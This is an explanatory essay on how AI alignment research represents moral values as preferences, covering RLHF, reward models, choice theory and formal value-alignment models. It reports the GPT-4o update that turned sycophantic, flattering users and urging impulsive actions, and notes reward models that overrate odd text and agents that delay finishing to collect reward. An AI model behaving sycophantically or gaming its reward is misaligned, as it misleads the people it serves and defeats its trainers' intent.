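# Modelling Moral Values as Preferences in AI Alignment

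## The question and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act reliably on the values of one or more people. Much of the work in this field represents those values as preferences. People compare two options, and developers use the collected comparisons to train the system towards options that people would rank highly. Li notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026) that most AI systems in wide use rest on the assumption that a machine whose behaviour matches human preferences will also match human values.

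A chat assistant can learn which replies people choose without learning why they choose them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model in its ChatGPT assistant, that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In training the update, OpenAI had added a reward signal, a score the model is trained to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Some expert testers thought the new version's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it, so OpenAI launched the update. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had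 been holding sycophancy in check, and that the clicks had probably made the problem worse because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran experiments in which 2,405 participants considered a quarrel with another person and received either sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI replies. Those who received sycophantic replies became 25% to 62% more convinced that they were in the right, depending on the study, and 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. The effects were smallest in live chats about participants' own past conflicts, the setting closest to ordinary use.

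A system fitted to those ratings would learn that people favour validation, but not whether they would stand by that preference after seeing its effect on their friendships. The question is whether a model of people's preferences is enough to make a machine act on their values and, if not, what else the machine needs to represent.

The same gap appears in the datasets that developers use. A reward model is a learned function that scores a system's outputs, usually fitted to people's comparisons of pairs of outputs. It can accurately predict which of two replies a person will pick without showing why. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for the reasons by extracting describable features from seven datasets of such comparisons and testing which ones were associated with winning. On LMArena, a website where the public votes between rival models' replies,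 refusals were 31 percentage points less likely to win, with length held constant. In HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons by paid annotators, replies that went along with violent or illegal requests were 14 points less likely to win. The researchers note that these are correlations, so the features may not have caused the choices. But a developer who pools the two datasets, which is common practice, may train on contradictory signals that take the same form, a record that one reply beat another. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in the LMArena data, a safety score rose by 37% with no loss of general performance. Someone first had to decide that those votes should not count, a decision that could not be made from the votes alone.

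### Basic terms

A preference is a person's ranking of one option or outcome above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the standard form as "Agent A prefers X to Y". The general claim "X is better than Y" is a value judgement but not a preference, because it doesn't refer to an agent who holds it. Calling something good doesn't state a preference either, because it doesn't compare that thing with anything else.

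A preference ordering ranks a whole set of options. In the standard theory, the ordering is complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitive means that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Suppose a user shows an assistant a weak short story, and the assistant can reply with blunt criticism, tactful criticism or praise. If the user prefers tactful criticism to blunt criticism, and blunt criticism to praise, then by transitivity the user must also prefer tactful criticism to praise.

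The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap to a preferred stamp. Starting with A, the collector trades for C, then for B, then for A again, and ends up with the original stamp and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that the collector will pay something for every swap, no matter how many came before, and critics of transitivity can reject that assumption.

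A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Tact, bluntness and praise might get 3, 2 and 1, but 100, 2 and 1 would work equally well, because so far only the order matters. The gaps between the numbers become meaningful once the user also ranks gambles. If the user is indifferent between getting bluntness for certain and a coin toss between tact and praise, then the utility of bluntness is exactly halfway between the other two.

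A moral value is something a person considers right or worth upholding, such as honesty or fairness, and uses as a standard for judging options. A value system is a set of values and their relative importance to a person or group. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz holds that people everywhere share a fixed set of basic values and resolve conflicts among those values by their order of importance. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) summarises his theory.

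The short story example shows why values and orderings need separate names. One writer ranks the tactful reply first, the blunt one second and the praise last because she values honesty and, less strongly, kindness. Another ranks them the same way because he wants to sell the story and needs to know its faults. Their orderings match, so no number of comparisons among these three replies would distinguish the two writers. They may well disagree, though, about where to rank a fourth reply that improves the story by copying a plot from another author.

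"Alignment" has no settled definition. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers and found broad agreement on the general idea, but the definitions varied, were often shallow and were sometimes missing. Some researchers define alignment as coordinating the objective functions of people and machines, which makes utility part of the problem from the start. Others define it as a fit between values and social norms. McKinlay and colleagues propose defining it as an ongoing process in which people and machines express abstract values and put them into practice in varied contexts.

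### Three meanings of preference

Many disputes about preferences turn on what the word means. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, separates several uses with everyday examples. A waiter who asks whether a diner would prefer soup or salad wants to know what the diner chooses. Someone who remarks that a dog prefers ground beef to dry food means that the dog enjoys it more. When Margaret Thatcher preferred one policy to another, she was reporting neither a choice nor an enjoyment, but a judgement that one policy was better. Such a judgement can be partial. Thatcher might have objected to state health care on ideological grounds and favoured strengthening the National Health Service on political ones. To reach a total judgement she would have had to settle that conflict and weigh everything else she thought relevant. (Hausman also lists favouring, as in racial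 preferences in hiring, which gives someone an advantage without implying any such comparison.)

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) find that a mathematical ranking of one option above another can be read in the same three ways, as choice, liking or all-things-considered judgement. The mathematics is identical in each case, so the three are easy to confuse. A thumbs-up records something close to liking, while returning to the same chatbot the next day is a choice. The quality ratings in the sycophancy experiments look more like judgements, but partial ones, because each participant saw only one kind of reply and could not compare its effects with those of the other.

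Hausman argues that preferences in economics mostly are, and should be, total judgements. Erik Angner's *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) rejects both claims and denies that economics needs the kind of explicit definition Hausman seeks. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book), some behavioural economists go further and treat preferences as a methodological tool, an indirect way of capturing habits, perceived duties and legal constraints. An economist who wants to predict demand can perhaps leave open what preferences are, but the designer of an AI system has less room to do so, because the system will learn to satisfy whichever kind of preference the designer records.

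### How preferences came into AI

Nineteenth-century economists mostly explained decisions by the pursuit of pleasure. They held that a person preferred X to Y because X gave more pleasure, and they called the amount of pleasure "utility." Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909 attacked this view. Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should confine themselves to the order in which people rank things. This reversed the explanation by making preference the basic notion and utility a way of representing it.

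In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to the mind. Economists have largely not gone that far, but they have kept the idea that choices reveal preferences. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed formally how to turn preferences that meet certain conditions into numerical utilities.

Computer science adopted both the numbers and the method of inference. Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace a second lineage through control theory, where engineers around 1960 were already estimating the utility a system would collect over a future period. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, inherited that idea. In inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from 2000, the program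 instead observes a person's behaviour and infers the reward that the person seems to be pursuing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's comparisons and uses it to train a language model.

Researchers adopted preferences partly for convenience. Nobody can write down a formula for a kind tone or a clear explanation, but most people can say which of two replies they like better. The RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes preferences as "what we reach for when there is no right answer". They became central to RLHF as researchers looked for a way to optimise objectives as complicated as human values.

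### What "preferences are enough" can mean

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the name "preferentist" to an approach that they set out in four theses:

1. Human behaviour is well modelled as approximately maximising the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. Rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
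3. A system aligned with one person acts so as to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
4. A system aligned with several people acts so as to maximise the satisfaction of their preferences in aggregate, that is, after some procedure has combined them.

They present these theses as a cluster of views, and say that most approaches to alignment assume at least two. Someone can reject one thesis and still accept another. For example, a person who thinks that people choose badly may reject the description of behaviour, yet still want a machine to serve the preferences that people would have on reflection. Defenders of the programme consider it unfinished. Stuart Russell, a prominent defender, counts antisocial preferences and preference change among its open problems.

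The theses involve three separate claims, and "preferences are enough" can mean any of them: that preferences can represent moral values, that they are sufficient evidence of those values, or that they are the right target for an agent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw much the same distinction when they object to treating preferences as "ontologically, epistemologically, or normatively basic".

One argument for representation is that any value that ever affects a person's judgement must show up somewhere in a complete ranking of every possible course of events. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that such a ranking would be impossibly long and would give almost no guidance in a situation it did not already contain. A useful model has to be compact, so it has to extend a person's known rankings to new cases. To do that, they argue, it needs the values and reasons from which people construct their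 rankings. The two writers with the same ordering illustrate the difficulty of extending rankings without this information.

Even if preferences can represent moral values, people's answers and choices may be poor evidence of those preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers often express no real preference, and that this problem is pervasive on the complex, value-laden questions that matter most. If so, better methods of combining answers will not help, because some of the answers don't reflect any preference. Genuine choices can also mislead. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that observed behaviour, even with a rule favouring simpler explanations, cannot distinguish a person who pursues certain preferences imperfectly from one who acts against their own preferences.

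Preferences can be good evidence of what people value but a poor target, just as a patient's reports of pain are evidence of injury but silencing them is not the doctor's goal. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, shows that this difference affects how developers ought to collect comparisons. Annotators may stand in for the designers, applying the designers' standards to cases the designers have no time to judge. A suitable question is then which reply best fits company policy, and the designers may overrule any answer they dislike. Annotators may instead supply evidence about some fact, such as whether most people would find a reply offensive, and that evidence can be mistaken. Or they may hold authority, as a representative sample of the public entitled to decide what the system should be able to produce. Their answers then give the designers a reason to act whether or not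 the designers agree.

How to interpret routine quality checks depends on which of these roles the annotators have. Disagreement among them suggests error if they are reporting a fact, but is expected if they are representing a divided public. In the second case, a developer who discards the dissenters loses part of the result. Coyne finds that researchers seldom state in published work on RLHF which role their annotators have.

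The plausibility of each claim depends on which meaning of preference it uses. Choices are easy to record and so attractive as evidence, but few people would want a machine to serve every choice they make. Considered judgements are a much better target, but hardly anyone has a large dataset of them. Researchers who collect choices and then defend them as if they were considered judgements skip the hardest step, which is getting from one to the other.

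### What alignment papers assume

Smart and colleagues tried to measure how far alignment research relies on preferences. They began with four influential papers, published between 2017 and 2022, on training language models and other agents from human feedback. They then gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. After sorting these by citation count and dropping those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, they kept 94. Two of five annotators read each paper and answered thirteen questions about it, each with two possible answers and a "not applicable" option.

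| Question | Most common answer | Share of papers | Agreement between annotators | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper define or describe value? | No | 79% | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| Are values revealed preferences or prescribed principles? | Preferences | 82% | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Does the paper use utility maximisation? | Yes | 87% | 84.2% | 0.37 |
| Are values measurable? | Yes | 90% | 88.8% | 0.54 |
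| Are values static or dynamic? | Static | 53% | 51.0% | 0.13 |
| Is the account of values thin or thick? | Thin | 66% | 52.8% | 0.24 |

Only 9% of the papers treated principles as the basis of values, and 91% did not specify whose values they discussed. In this rubric, a "thick" account describes values within the social setting where people hold them, and 3% of the papers gave one.

The last two columns help show how reliable each result is. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The annotators agreed only about half the time on whether a paper treated values as static, so the 53% figure is very weak evidence. The same is true of the results on thin and thick accounts. The findings on preferences and on utility maximisation are more reliable. The finding on definitions falls in between. Kappa tends to be low when most answers are the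 same, but the annotators still disagreed on about one paper in four. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85%, but the fifteen figures they give average about 70%.

The choice of starting papers also matters, because a search that begins with the founding papers of RLHF will mostly find work that uses RLHF or reacts to it. Smart and colleagues concede that utility maximisation is built into that method. The 82% and 87% figures therefore describe the preference-learning tradition up to 2024 better than they describe alignment research as a whole, and they don't cover any change since. McKinlay and colleagues provide some independent support for the finding on missing definitions. They searched a different database, did not start from RLHF papers, and screened for papers that at least attempted to define value alignment. They still found that some definitions set a broad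 goal without giving any direction for achieving it.

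## How moral values are modelled as preferences

Researchers turn values into preferences in two main ways. In the explicit method, a modeller picks a value, such as equality, and writes a function that scores how much better one state of the world is than another in that respect. In the learned method, nobody has to name a value. People compare pairs of outputs, and a program searches for scores that would account for their choices.

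### Writing a value as a function

*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) works out the explicit method in detail. It describes the world as sets of states, actions and transitions, where each transition leads from one state to another through an action. For example, paying a salary leads from a state in which a worker has x euros to one in which she has x plus her salary.

In this model, a value is a function over pairs of states. For a given agent and value, Prf(s, s′) is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how much the agent prefers state s′ to state s with respect to that value. A positive number means the agent prefers s′, a negative number means it prefers s, and 0 means it is indifferent. The agent can be a person or software. Two agents who both care about equality may score the same change of state differently.

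Each score concerns a single value, so it is a partial judgement in Hausman's sense. The definition restricts only the range of the scores. It doesn't require them to be transitive, or require the score for moving from s to s′ to be the opposite of the score for moving back. A modeller who wants a proper preference ordering has to add those conditions.

A world with 1,000 states has almost a million ordered pairs, far too many to score by hand. Sierra and colleagues therefore tie each value to a set of properties that someone can check in a given state. For equality between men and women, the relevant properties might include equal salaries and equal parental leave, but not whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000. The score depends only on how far the relevant properties hold before and after the change:

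Prf(s, s′) = f(P(s), P(s′))

Here P(s) is the degree to which state s satisfies the properties, and f turns the two degrees into a score. The simplest f is subtraction. If the properties hold to degree 0.3 before a reform and 0.7 after it, the reform scores 0.4.

Sierra and colleagues leave P and f, which contain much of the moral content, to future work. Someone still has to decide whether equal leave matters as much as equal pay, and whether a 10% pay gap counts as nearly equal or plainly unequal. The paper also describes P as both a probability and a degree of satisfaction, but a 90% chance of equal pay is not the same as a certain 10% pay gap.

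### Scoring a norm

The purpose of the scores is to evaluate norms. In this model, a norm is a rule about when an agent may take an action and what follows from it. Norms change where transitions lead. Under a 20% income tax, paying the salary leads to a state in which the worker has x plus only 80% of it. A path is a chain of transitions, each starting where the previous one ended. The alignment of a norm with a value is the average score over every transition on every path that the norm allows:

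alignment = sum of all transition scores ÷ number of transitions

Suppose the value is honesty, and the norm requires a writing assistant to name a story's main fault. On one path, the assistant names the fault (0.4) and then gives a frank opinion of the ending (0.2). On another, the writer is upset and the assistant understates the fault (−0.1), but it corrects itself when she asks again (0.3). The scores for the four transitions add up to 0.8, so the alignment is their average, 0.2. If the same calculation without the norm gave 0.05, the norm's relative alignment would be 0.15. Most worlds contain too many paths to list, so Sierra and colleagues recommend averaging over a random sample of paths of fixed length.

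The formula measures improvement, which can give odd results when things are already good. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) adapts the model and applies it to a self-driving car that can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. A norm of always driving slowly keeps the car safe but scores 0 for alignment with safety, because nothing improves. A norm of driving fast when safe scores about −0.22. The formula correctly ranks the slow norm higher, but a score of 0 does not by itself show that the car is safe.

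If f is subtraction, adding the scores along a path leaves only the difference between its first and last states. A path on which equality collapses and then fully recovers gets the same total as one on which equality never changes. Sierra and colleagues mention that a modeller who prefers steady improvement to fluctuation could take the variance of the scores into account.

Sierra and colleagues also give every transition equal weight, as if all were equally likely, so a rare disaster counts as much as an ordinary commute. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic. Barez and Torr average within each path first and then across paths, which changes the result when paths differ in length. If the first path in the honesty example had three transitions (0.4, 0.2 and −0.1) and the second had one (0.3), Sierra and colleagues' formula would still give 0.2, but Barez and Torr's would give about 0.23.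 Neither rule has an obvious moral justification. Barez and Torr note that nobody has yet validated their version empirically.

### Equality in the prisoner's dilemma

Sierra and colleagues illustrate the model with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A state is the pair of total payoffs that the players, α and β, have accumulated. The norms are three tax rules, which change the payoffs as follows (α's payoff first).

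| Choices | No tax | Incremental tax | Fixed tax of one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| α cooperates, β defects | 0, 9 | 0, 4 | 0, 6 |
| α defects, β cooperates | 9, 0 | 4, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Both defect | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

They then write four functions for how α might understand "equality". One rewards any narrowing of the gap between the players, two are compromises between equality and α's own gain, and the last rewards α's own gain regardless of equality. For each function, they sample 20,000 ten-round paths with players who either always make the same choice or choose at random.

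Under the strict version of equality, the incremental tax did best whenever one player always made the same choice. The fixed tax did no better than no tax, because taking a third from both players leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Under the two compromises, the norms tied unless β always defected, in which case the incremental tax did best. Under pure self-interest, neither tax ever did better than no tax. When both players chose at random, no norm did clearly better than the others under any of the functions, which Sierra and colleagues attribute to the equality that random play already produces.

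The results show only how the norms rank, and the margins can be small. Suppose both players start with nothing, α always cooperates and β defects in five rounds out of ten. Without tax they finish with 30 and 75, a gap of 60% of the larger total. Under the incremental tax they finish with 15 and 35, a gap of 57%. Spread over ten rounds, the alignments are −0.060 and −0.057. Both are negative because the players began equal and could only become less equal. The incremental tax ranks higher, but it halves α's total for a slight gain in equality. It also leaves players no better off under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection, but the simulation cannot show any effect on behaviour because the players don't respond to incentives.

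One of the compromise formulas is described as favouring α's gain only when equality does not fall, but it subtracts half of β's proportional gain from half of α's. If both players have 10 and α rises to 19 while β stays at 10, the formula gives about +0.24, even though the players have become less equal. This kind of mistake is easy to make and hard to notice because any function with the right range counts as a value in the model.

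*Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2020) looked for pairs of strategies in which neither player could improve their alignment by switching alone. It scored equality from 1, when the players had the same wealth, to −1, when one player had everything. Among players who cooperated with a fixed probability, every pair with equal probabilities was stable if both valued equality. Always defecting together was therefore as good as always cooperating together, although it left both players with half as much. If one player valued personal gain instead, the only stable outcome was for both to defect in every round, with the player who valued equality matching the other's defection.

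The result changed when α could react to the previous round, for example by copying β's last move. If both players valued equality, lasting cooperation was then the only stable outcome. The same value function led to quite different behaviour depending on the strategies available, and it did not depend on whether the players were rich or poor in either case.

### What the explicit model assumes

Sierra and colleagues state four assumptions. They treat values as mental standards that guide an agent's reasoning, drawing on Schwartz's theory. They treat norms as social tools that encourage or discourage behaviour through incentives. They place the agents in a regulated system whose current state is unique and the same for everyone. Finally, they take a consequentialist view, in which a value's worth depends entirely on the outcomes of the actions it favours.

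Consequentialism is the most important assumption because it lets the score depend only on two states, not on the action that connects them. If a lie and an honest answer lead to the same state, they get the same score. A modeller can avoid this by writing "the assistant lied" into the description of the later state, but then the states have to include a record of how they came about.

Sierra and colleagues add in a footnote that consequentialism "eventually commits to commensurable values", meaning values that share a common scale. They don't commit to a particular way of combining the scores, and they note that the result can depend on whether scores are combined first across values or across people.

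### From choices to scores

The learned method needs a theory of how people choose, so that a program can work backwards from choices to scores. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, named after a distribution in physics. It holds that the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with the option's expected utility:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × expected utility)

The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably a person picks the better option. When β is 0, choices are random, and as it grows they approach perfect consistency. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that one justification for the formula is that it adds as little information as possible beyond certain constraints drawn from the observed behaviour. The formula is also flexible enough to cover many kinds of feedback. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats each kind as a roughly reward-maximising choice from a set of options,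 including options the person was never shown.

With two options and β set to 1, Boltzmann rationality becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has long served to rank competitors from the results of their matches:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's

If A and B have the same score, the model predicts that people choose A half the time. If A scores 1 point higher, it predicts 73%, with 88% for 2 points and 95% for 3. Each extra point multiplies the odds of choosing A by about 2.7. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, as the RLHF Book points out, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them.

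These scores measure how predictably people prefer one option to another, not how much the choice matters. If 95% of people prefer a reply without spelling mistakes, that reply leads by 3 points. If people split evenly over whether an assistant should help someone hide an affair, the two replies get equal scores, even if everyone considers that question far more serious than spelling.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to this model. Every reply has a fixed true utility. Each annotator perceives that utility with a personal bias and picks whichever reply seems better. The differences between these biases follow the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve. Under these assumptions, annotators disagree about hiding an affair because their biases lead to errors in judging a question that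 has a correct answer.

The choice of curve also affects the estimated gap between two options' scores. If the biases follow the more familiar normal distribution, the result is the Thurstone model of 1927. A 99% win rate implies a gap 4.6 times as large as a 73% win rate does under Bradley-Terry, but only about 3.8 times as large under Thurstone.

### Fitting a reward model and training on it

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) established the modern form of the method on video games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and indicated which they preferred. A neural network learned scores that fitted their answers, while the agent learned to earn high scores. With about an hour of feedback, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which they did not know how to write a reward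 by hand.

For text, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the score. They feed it both replies from a comparison and compute a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the person's choice, as calculated from the two scores. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen reply scores 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty over the whole dataset.

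Most replies appear in only one comparison. By contrast, Sun and colleagues cite a public leaderboard where 130 chatbots shared 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 each. A leaderboard can estimate each competitor's score directly, but a reward model has to infer a reply's score from its resemblance to other replies, even when nobody has judged that reply. Its scores therefore depend on which features of the text happen to go with winning or losing. For example, Movva and colleagues found that refusals tended to lose on LMArena.

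*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the procedure behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, which the researchers used to train a starting model. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine replies, and each set yielded between 6 and 36 pairs for training the reward model. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to raise the scores that the reward model gave the language model's replies. They subtracted a penalty that grew as those replies became more probable than they had been under the starting model, which discouraged the language model from producing strange text that the reward model overrated.

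The contractors whose judgements were used for training agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of contractors whose judgements they had been trained on, and 69.6% accurate for other contractors. The small drop suggests that the models learned something the contractors had in common, though the group was small and most of its members had passed the same screening test.

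Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put replies in the right order, since any scores with the same order pick out the same best reply. They show that an ordinary classifier can also do this. The right order is enough for choosing the best of several finished replies, but in InstructGPT-style training the size of the gaps between scores also matters, because the training objective balances each gain in score against a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

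According to the November 2026 edition of the RLHF Book, developers now combine RLHF at this stage of training with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify, such as mathematics. They still rely mainly on preferences for tasks that a program can't check.

### Why choices do not fix a utility function

Even unlimited data would leave the scores partly undetermined. For example, a modeller can add a constant to every score, which is harmless only when the alternatives are equally long. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) considers tasks that end on success or failure, with reward at each step. Adding a point per step leaves comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged, but it can make an agent delay finishing to collect more points.

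A deeper problem is that choices reflect both what people want and how well they choose. The Boltzmann formula predicts that someone will choose the higher-scored of two options 88% of the time if β is 1 and the gap between the scores is 2, and also if β is 2 and the gap is 1. A careless person with a strong preference can therefore produce the same data as a careful person with a mild one. If β could be negative, so could someone whose scores are all reversed and who tends to choose what they like least.

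*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. It divides a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. For example, a user who always picks the most flattering reply may want flattery and choose well, want candour and choose badly every time, or have no preference and click out of habit. Observing more of her choices would not show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same choices.

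For any behaviour, there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function, so every reward function is compatible with everything a person does. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer can predict their behaviour perfectly. A machine also can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously, because whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it falls short by at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

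Scientists often choose the simpler of two theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Reversing both adds only a few symbols to the program, so the explanation that the user wants candour is about as simple as the explanation that she wants its opposite. The explanation that she wants nothing is among the simplest.

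They also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer than these, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, it would have to specify why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is a conjecture backed by informal arguments, and program length depends on the programming language. The reversal result doesn't rely on the conjecture and needs only a language in which a minus sign adds little to a program's length.

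People constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these beliefs normative assumptions and argue that people could not have learned them from observation alone. A machine that infers preferences needs such assumptions too.

### Assumptions about human error

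Boltzmann rationality with a positive β is one such assumption. It holds that people tend to choose what they value and make more mistakes when two options are close in value. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that, if the assumption is correct and β is known, unlimited comparisons between freely chosen stretches of behaviour determine the reward for everything that can actually happen. A narrower range of comparisons leaves some ambiguity about the reward, but *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) notes that the comparisons still determine the best course of action, provided the people making them can see everything relevant.

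The inference depends on people making mistakes. If tactful criticism beats blunt criticism 73% of the time, and blunt criticism beats praise 88% of the time, the inferred gaps in value are 1 and 2. Someone who always made the same choices would reveal only the order of the options. Skalse and colleagues stress that the inference relies heavily on the exact form of the assumed noise, which real people are unlikely to match. They also find that a reward learned in one environment may be almost unconstrained in another where actions have different consequences.

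Researchers have adjusted the assumption in several ways. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people sometimes slip even when the difference is obvious. Their model therefore never predicts that a person will choose the preferred option more than 95% of the time, however large the gap. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating β is particularly harmful and that estimating it from data helps. A program that overestimates β can mistake a slip for a real preference.

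None of these adjustments corrects errors that all favour the same kind of reply. If a flattering reply wins 73% of the time because flattery biases people's judgement, the Bradley-Terry model scores it 1 point higher than the alternative. Collecting more comparisons only makes that estimate more precise.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a different assumption, resource rationality, which explains many apparent errors as sensible uses of limited time and attention. A program built on this assumption gives more weight to choices people make after longer thought. They suggest it may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because it rules out planners that work against a person's own aims. It does so by presuming that people try to get what they value, which is reasonable for most people but is still supplied by the designer.

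### What makes both methods attractive

Utility functions are attractive partly because they represent preferences compactly. A function over a few checkable properties, or a network that scores any text, also covers cases that nobody has ranked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this advantage, though they criticise utility functions on other grounds.

Both methods also produce numbers that people can check, although the numbers are only as reliable as the scoring behind them. A city could compare two tax rules by their alignment with equality, and a developer can test a reward model on choices that were not in its training data. A written principle such as "be honest" cannot be tested this way until someone decides how to score it.

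The methods are also neutral about content. The same formulas work for equality, privacy or greed, so engineers can build a system without first settling which moral theory is right. In Sierra and colleagues' example, even a function that rewards personal gain regardless of equality counts as a reading of "equality". In the learned method, researchers make moral decisions when they write instructions for annotators. The InstructGPT researchers told their contractors to put helpfulness first when comparing replies for training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because those were what the researchers really cared about.

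## How values generate preferences

Critics of the preferentist approach argue that a system which has learned only people's preferences is likely to go wrong when it meets options that nobody has compared. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People construct their preferences from their values and other reasons.
2. People with different values can have the same preferences over all the options they are used to.
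3. Some new options will divide these people, because the options separate properties that used to occur together.
4. An agent can act well in new situations only if it anticipates what people would prefer there.
5. Therefore the agent has to model people's values as well as their preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue for the first premise and the conclusion. Franz Dietrich and Christian List, who study rational choice, have developed a formal theory that makes the other steps precise.

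Standard decision theory takes a person's preferences as given and doesn't explain where they come from. Dietrich and List (2016) point out in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* that this limits both explanation and prediction. If someone chose teaching over banking, saying that she preferred teaching explains little. We understand her choice better if we know that she saw teaching as a way to contribute to society and banking as a way to make money, and that she ranked contributing higher. A ranking inferred from her past choices also covers only the options in those choices. If she has ranked an apple above a banana and a banana above a coconut, we can't use that ranking to predict where she would place a mango.

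Some evidence for the first premise comes from framing experiments, in which people reverse their choice between the same two options when the wording changes. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, explain such reversals by a change in the properties that people notice. A rival explanation is that wording carries information. A surgeon who describes an operation by its survival rate may seem to recommend it, and a patient who picks up on this has changed her beliefs, not her values. Dietrich and List doubt that information can explain every shift. Their example is a man fighting alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he expects the tempting properties of wine to reverse his preference once he is inside, even though he doesn't expect to learn anything new about wine. The example supports the claim that preferences depend on what people attend to, but it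 doesn't show how large a part moral values play.

### Property-based preferences

In the 2010 paper, a property is a characteristic that an option has or lacks, such as being vegetarian. A person's motivational state, M, is the set of properties that the person focuses on when forming preferences. Dietrich and List call these properties motivationally salient, and they leave it to psychology to determine which properties are salient when. A weighing relation ranks combinations of properties. Together, the motivational state and the weighing relation determine the person's preferences:

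x ≽ y in state M if and only if {properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}

Here ≽ means "at least as preferred as", and ≥ is the weighing relation. A person's preferences are property-based if a single weighing relation yields their preference ordering in every motivational state they can be in.

Dietrich and List illustrate this with four cakes. One is both sweet and healthy, one is only healthy, one is only sweet, and one is neither. The person's weighing relation is:

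{sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > { }

This one relation produces four different orderings of the cakes.

| Salient properties | Ordering of the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweet and healthy | Both > healthy only > sweet only > neither |
| Sweet | Both = sweet only > healthy only = neither |
| Healthy | Both = healthy only > sweet only = neither |
| None | All four equal |

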